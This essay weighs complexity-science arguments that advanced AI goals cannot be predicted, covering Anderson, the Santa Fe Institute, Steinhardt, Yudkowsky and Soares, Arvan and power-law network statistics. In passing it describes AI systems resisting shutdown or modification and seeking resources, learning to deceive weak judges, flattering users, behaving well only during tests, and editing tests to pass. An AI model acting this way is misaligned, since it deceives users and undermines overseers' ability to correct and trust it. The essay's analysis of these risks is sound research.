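# How Much Weight Alignment Arguments from Complexity Science Deserve

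## What complexity science is and what kinds of claim it makes

Complexity science studies complex systems, which have many interacting parts and overall behaviour that is hard to infer from the individual parts. Ant colonies, stock markets, brains and the weather are common examples. Researchers call a system a complex adaptive system if its parts also change in response to one another and to their surroundings, as traders do. They take most of their mathematics from physics and computer science and apply it to biology, economics and the social sciences, hoping that systems with very different parts obey some of the same rules. Some writers on AI safety now apply complexity science to advanced AI and argue that nobody can predict or control the goals of such a complex system.

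### Where the field came from

The field's best-known early text, *More Is Different* by the physicist Anderson (1972), accepts that everything obeys the same few fundamental laws but denies that anyone can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Its first examples are molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens, and quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Chemists have measured no flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, and for a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms it no longer makes sense to expect any. All these molecules obey the same laws, but the behaviour of the small ones is a poor guide to that of the large ones. Anderson's most striking example is superconductivity,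 the loss of electrical resistance in very cold metals, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the laws they needed.

Anderson's argument is narrower than its later reputation suggests. He thought it nearly impossible to derive a large system's behaviour from its parts, but that taking the system apart could be very fruitful. The article doesn't rule out predicting a large system's behaviour by studying the system itself.

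The Santa Fe Institute began with weekly talks at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the chemist George Cowan and senior colleagues discussed a new research centre without departments, as German recounts in *Conception to birth*. The physicists David Pines and Murray Gell-Mann joined them. The group incorporated the institute in May 1984, at first as the Rio Grande Institute because another organisation held the name they wanted. They planned to bring the tools of physics, computation and biology to the social sciences. Cowan recalled that "we were picking the people, not the topics" for the founding workshops that autumn, which Anderson attended.

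That may be part of why the members never agreed on what they were studying. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) describes the early field as in many ways a social movement, which brought artificial life, adaptive systems, fractals and chaos under one term. Horgan's *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995) reports that the physicist Seth Lloyd had counted at least 31 definitions of complexity. One measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by that measure a page typed by monkeys is more complex than *Finnegans Wake*. Complexity Explorer, the institute's teaching site, asked roughly ten researchers what complexity is. Some answered with interacting parts and emergent behaviour, others required that the parts learn, and one looked for power laws. A computer scientist declined to call systems complex and preferred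 to ask how much computation it takes to answer a particular question about a system.

These differences affect claims about prediction. The notebook page *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")*, by a researcher with long ties to the institute, reserves the term for systems that have no effective description in a few variables. Under that definition, it is nearly a tautology that complex systems are hard to predict, but calling a given system complex requires evidence. If "complex" only means "having many interacting parts", an AI model easily qualifies, and the claim that it is unpredictable needs separate support. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, yet one short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature.

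### The basic concepts

Emergence is the appearance, in a whole system, of behaviour that its parts do not show on their own. A single water molecule has no pressure and makes no waves. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) adds the stricter condition that the system must have a new, shorter description that still predicts it. Fluid dynamics meets this condition because it forecasts a flow without tracking any molecule. Emergence in this sense makes prediction and control easier, which is why engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics. Much of the writing on language models uses the same word for an ability that appears suddenly and unexpectedly in larger models. An argument is flawed if it relies on the physics for its authority but uses the word in this popular sense.

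Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems by where their structure comes from. In a fluid or a crystal, many near-identical parts follow simple rules, and those rules are enough to produce the structure. In organisms, economies and language models, the structure comes from a rich environment, and evolution or training adjusts the parts one by one. Results about the first group do not carry over to the second without further argument.

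Feedback is a chain of cause and effect that loops back to its starting point. It can damp a change, as a thermostat does with temperature, or amplify it, as when a microphone held near its own loudspeaker turns a quiet sound into a loud howl.

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For the sizes of events, it takes the form p(s) ∝ s^(−α), where p(s) is the frequency of events of size s. If α is 2, events twice as large are a quarter as common, whatever size one starts from, so there is no typical size. Human heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else of the same age.

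Criticality is the state of a system at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour, where small causes can have effects of every size. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism above about 770 °C. Just below that point the magnetisation M follows a power law, M ∝ (T_c − T)^β, where T_c is the critical temperature. In the physicist Per Bak's favourite example, a model sandpile builds itself up to a critical state, and the next grain may then move nothing or set off an avalanche of any size.

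Universality means that systems with different parts can share the same large-scale behaviour near a critical point. As a fluid approaches the temperature at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks roughly as the remaining temperature difference raised to the power 0.33. The magnetisation of certain magnets shrinks with about the same exponent as they approach their own critical temperature. Universality is probably the best reason to expect one law to cover unlike systems. But physicists established it for matter near critical points, so anyone applying it to a market or a neural network must first show that the system has such a point.

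Chaos is behaviour governed by fixed rules in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x). If two starting values differ by a millionth, the gap between their sequences grows by a factor of about two per step on average, and after about twenty steps the sequences no longer look alike. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. That average is still predictable, and is one half for nearly every starting value. Some researchers claim that computation and adaptation work best at the "edge of chaos", a supposed region between ordered and chaotic behaviour.

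### What it means for an AI model to have a goal

From here on, a goal of an AI system means an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied situations, whether or not the system wants anything. For example, a chess program has the goal of checkmate. Its moves differ from game to game and few people could predict them, but they lead to the same result. Predicting the goal is therefore a different task from predicting the moves, and often an easier one.

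Alignment is agreement between an AI system's goals or behaviour and what its developers or users intend. Much of the difficulty is that a system's behaviour in familiar situations can fit several goals, which leaves open what it will do in new ones. For example, a programming assistant that has always produced code that passes its tests may have the goal of writing working code or of passing the tests. Nobody can tell which until it meets a case where it could edit the tests instead.

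### Regularities, mechanisms and limits

Complexity scientists make claims of at least three kinds, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A regularity claim is that many systems follow the same law, for example that the sizes of earthquakes and stock-market swings both follow a power law. To test it, researchers need to measure many systems and check whether other curves might fit the data as well. Confirming the regularity doesn't establish its cause. Horgan compares such regularities to the bell curve, which describes both intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies, though hardly anyone thinks the two have a common cause.

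A mechanism claim is that systems of a certain kind organise themselves in a certain way. Someone has to check that the process takes place in the real system, because a matching curve is not enough. Horgan gives a case in which this check went badly. Sidney Nagel and colleagues at the University of Chicago watched an actual sandpile and found that it tended to alternate between standing still and collapsing in large avalanches, with no power law. Bak replied that other sandpile experiments confirmed his model. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who helped to found the institute, complained that colleagues who ran simulations had a "reminiscence syndrome", in which they noticed that the output looked like something in nature and at once treated the program as a model of it.

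A limit claim is that nobody can predict systems of a certain kind. The argument about AI goals is one example. There are two good ways to support such a claim. One is a proof about an exactly defined class of systems, with a demonstration that the real system belongs to that class. The other is a long record of capable people trying to forecast a stated quantity and failing. Either way, anyone making the claim has to name the quantity that can't be predicted. A researcher on Complexity Explorer points out that world oil consumption is fairly predictable while the price of oil is not, although both belong to the same economy.

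Bak's programme shows how easily these kinds of claim are confused. Its argument is that because many phenomena share a curve, "there must be a theory here", which moves from a regularity to a mechanism. James Crutchfield, another Santa Fe researcher, wanted more support for that step and told Horgan that a useful theory needs mechanisms as well as statistics.

### Two disputes on LessWrong

People who work on AI alignment have argued over whether complexity science is worth their time. Nora Ammann (2023) published a written dialogue, *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. One speaker starts with a strong prior that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap", having several times worked hard to understand papers from the Santa Fe circle and concluded that they had little content. In this speaker's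 view, a field makes progress when its members share a method for settling disputes, such as experiment or proof, and interdisciplinary work often lacks one.

The other speaker immediately declines to defend complex systems research as a field and concedes that some of the work under the label is hollow. That leaves a set of tools that researchers use across subjects, including network science, dynamical systems theory, control theory and other models. The hope for alignment is that some principles of intelligent behaviour apply to brains, markets and machines. Researchers could then study existing systems to learn about future AI systems that they cannot yet examine.

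The sceptic asks, "Where are the wins?" The defender offers complexity economics, which drops the assumptions that all agents are rational and alike and that markets are in equilibrium. The sceptic asks whether it works, and becomes slightly less doubtful after looking into one of its products, an index for forecasting national growth. The defender admits to having expected more visible successes by now, and lowers the estimate of the whole approach "a bit". The defender suggests that successes are hard to see partly because successful ideas join the mainstream and lose the complexity label.

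*Surviving the complexity winter* (2024), by the network scientist Petter Holme, independently supports that last point. It describes how older disciplines absorbed many of the field's core ideas of the 1990s, to the point where a management scholar saw no need to look to complexity science for new ones. The drawback of using this to defend the field is that if every success leaves the field, a shortage of successes can never count against it. It is fairer to judge each idea separately, whichever discipline now teaches it.

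Garrett Baker's *On Complexity Science* (2024), a post on the same forum, reaches a more positive verdict, though Baker initially had doubts about the field. Baker had found that its main textbook promised a theory without stating it, and that its central equations seemed to fit any dynamical system. The post includes an imaginary spokesperson who runs simulations of toy scenarios and draws sweeping conclusions, usually of the form "and therefore X is hard to predict". An interview with David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, changed Baker's mind. Krakauer limits the subject to adaptive systems. On this view, the question that unites economics, biology and AI is how particles would interact if they could think.

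Some of those who replied were unconvinced, and one found the questions interesting but the answers and methods not very informative. Another had often found it useful to recast problems as networks. A third compared complexity science to neural-network research before it had enough data and computing power, and expected deep learning to revive complexity science's simulations.

The most useful reply for the question of AI goals disputed the idea that thinking parts make a system hard to predict. It can be very hard to predict whether eddies will form when two fluids meet, though neither fluid thinks. John Doe does think, but anyone can predict that he will quit if his employer stops paying him, and this is easy to predict because he has a goal. So whether a system's parts adapt does not determine whether the system is predictable.

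### Four questions for every case

Arguments like these stay inconclusive until someone says what would count as success. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a standard that builds on Karl Popper's view that a good test is one the theory could easily have failed. A theory of the weather that predicts only that it will rain sometime next April is very unlikely to fail. Correctly predicting the five days on which it rains is more interesting, and predicting the rainfall on each is more interesting still. A theory earns credibility, or "money in the bank" in Meehl's phrase, by predicting facts that would be improbable without it.

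A precise prediction that narrowly misses can therefore count for more than a vague one that is correct. Suppose a quantity can lie between −1 and 1, and its measured value is 0.4. A theorist who predicted "above zero" was right, but the prediction covered half the range. One who predicted 0.1 to 0.3 was wrong, but the prediction covered only a tenth of the range and missed by a twentieth of it. By Meehl's standard, the second theory deserves more attention. Meehl also warned that in psychology almost everything correlates with almost everything else. In one large sample, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of the 550 items of a personality test. Where that is so, even a worthless theory will get the direction right about half the time.

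Applied to complexity science, the standard comes down to four questions.

1. What was predicted? "Advanced AI will sometimes surprise its developers" is rain in April. A limit claim is risky when it names the quantity that forecasters will fail to predict and the horizon beyond which they will fail.
2. Was it said before the data were seen? A flexible model can reproduce almost any known curve, so agreement that comes afterwards is worth much less.
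3. Did it beat a simpler rival? For a power law the rival is another curve with a long tail, and for a forecasting method it may be "the same as last year". For a limit claim it is the dull possibility that nobody has yet collected the right measurements.
4. Did it hold in a new domain? The computer scientist John Holland, one of the field's pioneers, promised principles that govern economies, ecologies and immune systems alike, and an argument from complexity to AI needs at least one such principle to travel. A law that holds for cities and fails for forests may still be a good law of cities, but it lends no support to a forecast about AI.

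## The argument that AI goals cannot be predicted because AI is complex

In its full form, the complexity argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI systems are complex adaptive systems.
2. Complex adaptive systems resist prediction and control.
3. So nobody can foresee which goals training will produce in an advanced AI.
4. So those goals will probably be bad for people.

Few writers assert all four steps. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI could help people to flourish, asserts the first without arguing for it, describing models as "complex adaptive systems that come with their own emergent dynamics". The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues for the first two and for a mild form of the third. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superhuman AI, hold the last two in a very strong form, but they argue from evolution and training data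 and don't need the first two. The fourth step needs a separate argument, because being unable to predict an AI's goal doesn't show that the goal will be bad.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, goes straight from the first step to the third. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can cope with almost any situation, including very unfamiliar ones. Minai argues that such a system must be a complex adaptive system because it would have to act without guidance and never stop learning. Developers could not anticipate every situation it would meet. Its values would be emergent and could change with experience.

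Yet Minai does not take the fourth step. He proposes "bounded alignment", in which an AI's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and compares this to what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of step 3, because someone who leaves a trained dog alone with visitors is predicting what the dog will and won't try to do.

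### Goals, actions and effects

Step 3 is about goals, but people often support it with evidence about something else. An observer can fail to predict the outcomes an AI system tends to bring about, the particular actions it takes to do so, or the further effects of those actions.

Writers on AI risk also use chess to separate goals from actions. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that it is easy to predict that the chess program Stockfish will win but hard to predict its moves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a system becomes more capable, observers grow less sure of what it will do next and surer of the outcome.

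This is only reassuring if the observers know the goal. Stockfish's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but nobody writes one into a language model. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment, since knowing that a system is aligned already means knowing what it will tend to bring about. For instance, a robot trained to find the red square in a maze might have learned only to prefer red ground, and might start painting the floor once it had red paint. They accept that nobody needs to predict every action of an AI to make it safe. But people do need to predict the kind of outcome it will pursue in situations unlike its training, which is the subject of step 3.

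Knowing a system's goal is also not enough to predict its effects. Someone who knew that Stockfish plays to win could not have predicted from that alone how chess programs would change the way professionals prepare, or how much easier they would make cheating. A system with a harmless and well-understood goal can still have harmful effects.

### Steinhardt on why complex systems are hard to control

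Steinhardt's essay *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (2023) makes the fullest case for the first two steps. It argues against the idea that the methods engineers use to make bridges and aircraft safe can also work for deep neural networks, the large networks of adjustable numbers behind current AI.

The essay begins with attempts at control that went wrong. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new roads attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. A park brings in a predator to reduce an invasive species, but the predator also eats native species. Central banks cut interest rates to stimulate growth, but investors take bigger risks, and a bubble forms and bursts.

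Steinhardt traces these failures to two hallmarks of complex adaptive systems: emergence, in the sense of Anderson's *More Is Different*, and feedback. They explain why such systems often resist change and why a small intervention can have a large effect. They also leave no obvious place to intervene, because several parts may do the same job. For example, when one street is closed, its traffic moves to the next.

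A system can be hard to control but easy to predict, and several of these examples show only that control is hard. A thermostat resists attempts to cool a room, but it behaves predictably. Planners who know that new roads attract drivers can forecast the extra traffic. During part of the COVID-19 pandemic, each infected person infected about one other on average, because people became careless when cases fell and careful when they rose. Steinhardt describes this as a "goal" that society seemed to have. The pattern frustrated many policies, but anyone who understood the feedback could have predicted it.

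Steinhardt argues that we cannot infer the goals of a complex system, including an AI, from its parts or its designers' intentions. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest although each ant follows simple rules, and an organisation's actual goals rarely match its mission statement. But Steinhardt also names two goals that complex adaptive systems often develop, self-preservation and growth. Steinhardt therefore treats AI goals as partly predictable.

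Steinhardt wrote in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet commonplace in deep networks, but expected them to arise. By Meehl's standard, this prediction is worth more than a general warning about surprises. If they do arise, it will be hard to attribute them to complexity. Steinhardt's list of complex adaptive systems includes traffic and the Earth's climate, which have no evident drive to survive or expand. Organisms have that drive because evolution favoured it. Steinhardt also cites Omohundro's (2008) argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources, but that argument would apply equally to a simple planning program. Part of Steinhardt's support comes from John Gall's 1975 book, a half-humorous collection of maxims about how systems fail.

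Steinhardt himself raises the most serious objection. Drivers, animals and firms adapt, while the units of a neural network do not, so the comparison may fail. Steinhardt calls this only a partial disanalogy, for two reasons. First, adaptive structures could form at a level between the single unit and the whole network. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, part of the brain's activity seems to preserve itself by generating reasons to keep obeying the compulsion. Second, a deployed model interacts with users, other AI systems and the internet, which do adapt. Some users, for example, search for prompts that get around its safeguards. The first reason shows only that adaptive structures are possible. The second is solid, but it places the complexity outside the model, so it bears more on the effects of AI than on its goals.

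The essay's practical advice also makes sense only if developers can roughly foresee how their training choices will affect a model's goals. Steinhardt recommends training models from early on to accept being shut down, and training them to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. He also recommends starting with high-quality oversight, because a model that begins with easily fooled judges could improve its deception step by step as the judges improve.

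One critic commented that the essay's main thesis is partly circular, since people tend to define complexity by how hard a system is to understand. That objection applies to Herbert Simon's 1962 definition, which Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) quote with approval in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, but not to Steinhardt's, which defines a complex adaptive system by its many interacting, adapting components. Anyone who relies on Simon's definition has already assumed part of step 2 and so has more to prove in step 1. But Simon's definition, like Anderson's argument, concerns only inference from the parts, so it gives no reason to expect that a developer who trains whole models and watches what they do will fail.

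The same critic objected that Steinhardt's examples are mostly single attempts at control, whereas people who can try repeatedly learn from each failure. This is a good objection to some of the examples. Central banks revisit their interest rates every few weeks, and AI developers test and retrain their models many times. But repetition helps less when the system adapts to the attempts. Steinhardt points out that repeated low doses of an antibiotic breed resistant bacteria, and repeated training against weak judges might similarly produce models that are better at deceiving them. To learn from a failure, people must also notice it and still be able to try again.

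The critic's complaint about modularity, the practice of building a system from separable parts, seems correct. Steinhardt argues that modularity works poorly in complex systems, on the grounds that the branches of the US government have found ways to exceed their original powers. But the essay doesn't make the relevant comparison, with a government that has no separate branches.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on unpredictable proxies

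Yudkowsky and Soares write that whatever training method developers use, a mature AI will end up with preferences that are "practically impossible to predict". They consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that these preferences will match human ones. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* quotes this passage and presents the company Mechanize's objection that a claim about existing training methods should rest on evidence from those methods.

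Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument draws on evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, illustrates it with squirrels. To store nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, a squirrel would have to understand winter and reproduction. That takes a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winter long before they could have evolved one. Natural selection instead produced a compulsion to hoard nuts. Similarly, a liking for sweetness used to lead people to nourishing food but now leads them to food that harms them. Yudkowsky and Soares call such desires "brittle proxies" because they stand in for what selection favoured, but stop promoting it when a creature gains intelligence and new options.

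They expect the same of gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to improve its score. It strengthens whatever improves behaviour at that moment, including shallow drives the developers did not intend.

Their other argument does not rely on biology. The training data may fit two goals equally well, such as helping users and getting users to say that they have been helped. A model that learns the second will flatter people, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that current chatbots have learned something like it. They add that theory had predicted this for decades. If so, the theory predicted roughly what kind of goal training would produce, a proxy close to whatever earned the reward. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "practically impossible to predict", even if nobody knows which proxy a far more capable AI would end up with or what it would do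 with more power.

Critics on LessWrong have disputed both the book's account of training and its comparison with evolution. Defenders of the book sometimes say that many different minds would pass the same tests, so no one can tell which one training will produce. One critic replied that this would have been a reasonable worry in 2005, when people could still suspect deep learning of being "super-chaotic". Since then, researchers have found that training favours simple functions that fit the data, so the candidates are far from equally likely. The critic thinks the real difficulty is knowing which data would lead to the behaviour people want. The critic does not conclude that alignment is easy, and expects inspecting the data to stop working once AIs train other AIs on machine-written data faster than people can read it. A defender answered that the simplest function fitting the data may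 be one that people would find strange and unsafe. That is a fair reply, but in making it the defender concedes that the data and the training procedure are the places to look for an answer.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a post on the same forum, compares AI developers to dog breeders. Breeders choose both the surroundings and the traits they reward, whereas natural selection had no intentions. Over about ten thousand years, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most of the breeds that attack people unprovoked were bred for aggression. The post adds that gradient descent is more precise than breeding, which has to wait for useful mutations. It also notes that a language model, unlike a dog's genes, can represent a concept such as human welfare. But it concedes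 that a model may understand what its developers want without adopting it, and that a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with better owners.

Defenders of the book answer with the example of the tiger, whose coat is bright orange. Its prey can't tell orange from green, so natural selection did nothing to dull it. Selection shapes only the traits it tests. Deliberate breeding has the same weakness. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs got the faces they wanted, but the dogs have trouble breathing. If AI training is like this, developers will mostly get the traits they test for, and the surprises will come in the ones they overlook. That is a real danger, but a more limited one than goals nobody can predict at all.

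Yudkowsky and Soares recommend caution with biological analogies. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that natural selection had to fit everything it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly. They think this makes friendliness less likely in AI, because genes that build a real friend are a compact way to build something that looks like one, while a large network has room for countless separate patterns of friendly conversation. The advocate of the breeding analogy draws a more hopeful conclusion from much the same difference. Since the analogy can support both conclusions, deciding between them requires experiments with trained models.

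### Arvan on the number of possible functions

In the *Scientific American* essay *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues from the number of functions a model could learn. A chessboard has only 64 squares, yet there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. ChatGPT has, by Arvan's figures, about 1.75 trillion adjustable numbers, and people can put it in endlessly many situations, so the number of functions it could learn is effectively infinite. One is to tell humans the truth. Another is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over them at a set date, and then to lie. Both fit every observation made before that date, so Arvan concludes that no test can show which one a model has learned.

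The comparison is logically sound, but it doesn't depend on AI being complex. Infinitely many hypotheses fit everything anyone has observed about a pocket calculator, including the hypothesis that it will start giving wrong answers next year. People trust the calculator because they think that hypothesis is very improbable. The risk from AI likewise depends on how probable the bad functions are, given what is known about training, and counting them doesn't establish that.

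Arvan's remedy faces the same difficulty. The essay recommends aligning AI as societies align people, through police, the military and social incentives. But any evidence that incentives work also comes from the past, and is consistent with the hypothesis that they will stop working on a set date. A narrower argument in the essay deserves more attention. A model with bad goals and some skill at strategy would have a reason to behave well during tests. This makes good test results weaker evidence than they look, and how much weaker depends on how well the model can recognise a test.

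### When the complexity lies in the world

Other writers apply complexity science to AI's surroundings, and their arguments mostly concern AI's effects. Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of AI control, considers a future AI that maintains and extends its own machinery. Each component has side effects on its surroundings. The AI can model and correct only some of these, and Ellen thinks that this share shrinks as the number of components grows. A few side effects will happen to help the components persist or multiply, and selection will preserve those, whatever the AI intended. Over a long time, conditions on Earth would drift towards what machines need and away from what people need.

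One reply is that some errors are inevitable but need not compound. People keep failure rates low in very complicated systems by adding backups and staying well below the systems' limits, and a more intelligent operator should do better. Ellen's side points to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though the company and its regulator both had procedures to prevent it. They also doubt that error correction, which works well for stored bits, could work for an economy run by machines.

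The dispute depends on how many further errors each error causes. Suppose that each error leads on average to r further errors after all corrections. If r is below 1, a single error leads to 1/(1 − r) errors in total, counting the first, which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, errors can multiply without limit. Ellen's argument requires r to end up above 1 however much effort the AI puts into correction. Selection is a reason to worry that it will, since selection favours errors that spread. But the number of components does not determine r, and one of Ellen's readers was right that Ellen asserts this step more than proves it.

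Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, places the complexity in society as a whole. The first of the paper's three claims is that alignment has no well-defined target, because people's values conflict and change, and AI may itself change them. Großmann also warns against treating every bad outcome as proof of misalignment. An AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000 could have been doing just what its users wanted, even if the invention caused great harm decades later.

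The second claim is that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, even with a fixed target. Großmann supports it with proofs about how hard it is to verify programs and with the familiar point about proxies. Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate, so a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

The third claim is that alignment would not be enough. Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed that when predictive policing software sends officers to an area, they observe more crime there because they are present, and the software then sends more officers. Großmann also cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that no experiment of this kind began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. Still, the experiments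 suggest that a system may behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well.

The complexity premise is more secure here than in any argument about the inside of a model, because nobody doubts that a society consists of adapting parts. But the third claim assumes for the sake of argument that developers have already got AI goals right, so it gives no reason to think those goals are unpredictable. Some of the effects are also predictable, since anyone could foresee the policing loop in similar software once Ensign and colleagues had described it.

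Kolt and colleagues argue that governments should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, should revise their rules as they learn, and should sometimes act before the evidence is complete. They reason that harms can spread from one network to another, as when a power cut disables internet connections and this causes further power cuts. The harm from waiting may then multiply, while the burdens of unnecessary precautions usually just add up. This argument is sensible where systems are that closely connected, and Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from AI that works in isolation. Their list of complex features is looser. It includes the growth in computing power used for training, but that growth was a steady four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, which makes it one of the easier things to forecast.

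### What each version would lead us to observe

These arguments share a vocabulary but make different predictions, and some of the predictions conflict.

| Claim | What is hard to predict | What we should observe if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Complex systems develop drives to survive and grow | Goals, if one looks only at the parts or at the developers' aims | Models from different developers increasingly resist modification and seek resources |
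| The goals that emerge from training are unforeseeable | Goals of every kind | People who know how developers trained a model forecast its goals no better than people who don't |
| Training produces brittle proxies | Which proxy a model acquires, and where it leads | Models pursue stand-ins for what earned reward, and do so more harmfully as they gain options |
| Training resembles selective breeding | Traits that developers do not test | Tested traits turn out roughly as intended, and surprises cluster in the others |
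| Infinitely many functions fit any test | Goals, until the AI gains power | Nothing distinctive before the failure |
| Selection among side effects defeats correction | Long-run effects | Errors in self-maintaining systems multiply as the systems grow, despite more correction |
| Society is the complex system | Effects on the world | Individually well-behaved systems cause harm together, and more of it where they are closely connected |

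A surprising incident is weak evidence for any one of these claims, because we would expect some surprises under nearly all of them. Comparisons between models are more informative. Suppose developers train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers at the start. If training is chaotic with respect to goals, the models should pursue unrelated things in new situations. If training produces proxies, the models should mostly pursue the same few proxies, and a forecaster who had studied the rewards should be able to name some of these in advance.

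## Power laws and the dispute over scale-free networks

Complexity science's most influential claim about a regularity concerns networks. A network consists of nodes joined by links, such as people joined by friendships or computers joined by cables, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. In *Emergence of scaling in random networks* (1999), the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that in three real networks the share of nodes with degree k follows a power law, p(k) ∝ k^(−α), "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents". In such a network, called scale-free, most nodes have few links, a few hubs have very many, and no degree is typical. Barabási and Albert argued that the pattern was universal, and many papers soon reported further examples, as Holme recounts in *Rare and everywhere* (2019).

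Barabási and Albert also proposed a mechanism, preferential attachment. Nodes join the network one at a time, and each links to existing nodes with a probability proportional to their degree. A node with 20 links is therefore ten times as likely to gain a new node's link as a node with two.

A short calculation shows why this produces a power law. Suppose each new node brings m links. After t nodes have joined, there are about mt links, and the degrees add up to 2mt because every link has two ends. A node with degree k gains on average m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) links per step, so a node that joined at step t₀ has about m√(t/t₀) links at step t. Only nodes that joined before step t × m²/k² have more than k links, and they make up a fraction m²/k² of the total. The share of nodes with exactly k links therefore falls as k^(−3), whatever m is.

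Rules other than preferential attachment can also produce a power law. *Emergent scale-free networks* lists several that researchers have proposed, including attachment to randomly chosen links. A new node that picks a link at random and joins one of its ends will connect to popular nodes more often, even though popularity is not part of the rule.

### What the exponent implies

Much of the interest in scale-free networks came from the fact that when α is below 3, the variance of the degrees grows without limit as the maximum degree K rises. Suppose α is 2.5 and degrees run from 1 to K. The average degree stays near 3 however large K is, but the average squared degree is about 3(√K − 1), which is 27 if K is 100, 297 if K is 10,000 and 2,997 if K is a million. The variance is the average squared degree minus the square of the average, so it grows too. If α is 3.5, the average squared degree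 never exceeds 5. The boundary is at 3 because the sum of k² × k^(−α) over all degrees k is finite only when α is above 3.

Squared degrees matter in epidemics because people with many contacts are more likely to catch an infection and can then pass it to more people. In a standard approximation, an infection that confers no immunity persists only if its transmission rate along each link, divided by the recovery rate, exceeds the average degree divided by the average squared degree. In the example with α at 2.5, this epidemic threshold is 1/√K, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.001 as K rises from 100 to a million. In an infinite network the threshold is zero, so even the weakest infection can persist.

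The same infinite variance makes a network resistant to random failure. A node that fails at random probably has few links, and enough hubs remain to keep a large part of the network connected unless all the nodes fail. Wang (2026) states in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* that both results hold for an infinite network with a finite average degree, in which the degrees of linked nodes are uncorrelated. Real networks are finite, so their thresholds may be very low but are not zero.

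### Why a straight line proves little

A power law appears as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, because taking logarithms gives ln p = constant − α ln k. According to Holme, until 2009 researchers typically drew this plot and claimed a power law if the points looked straight enough.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve, can look just as straight. If that bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope of the plot at degree k is −1 − (ln k − μ)/σ², which changes slowly when σ is large. With μ = 0 and σ = 2, the frequency falls about 20,000-fold between degrees 10 and 1,000, yet a straight line with slope −2.15 is never wrong by more than about 40%, an error that is hard to see on a plot covering such a range. In a network of 10,000 nodes, only about three would have more than 1,000 links, so random scatter would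 also hide much of the bend.

The average squared degree of this distribution is about 3,000 however large the network grows, so its variance is finite. A researcher who trusted the plot would report an exponent of 2.15 and wrongly infer an infinite variance. Anyone who judges power laws for earthquake sizes or language model errors by eye risks the same mistake.

### The test of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

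*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) replaced the practice of looking for a straight line on a log-log plot with a statistical procedure for identifying power laws. Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki explain the procedure clearly in *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024).

1. Choose a cutoff. Few researchers expect a power law to hold for the smallest degrees, so the procedure tries each degree in the data as a possible cutoff, k_min, and sets aside the nodes below it.
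2. Fit the exponent. For each cutoff, find the α that makes the remaining data most probable. If degrees could take any value and not only whole numbers, this would be α = 1 + n/Σ ln(k_i/k_min), where n is the number of remaining nodes. Then keep the cutoff for which the fitted and observed cumulative curves lie closest together, measured by the largest gap between them.
3. Test the fit. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit each in the same way and measure its gap. If fewer than a tenth of them have a gap as large as the real one, reject the power law. A true power law will fail this test about one time in ten.
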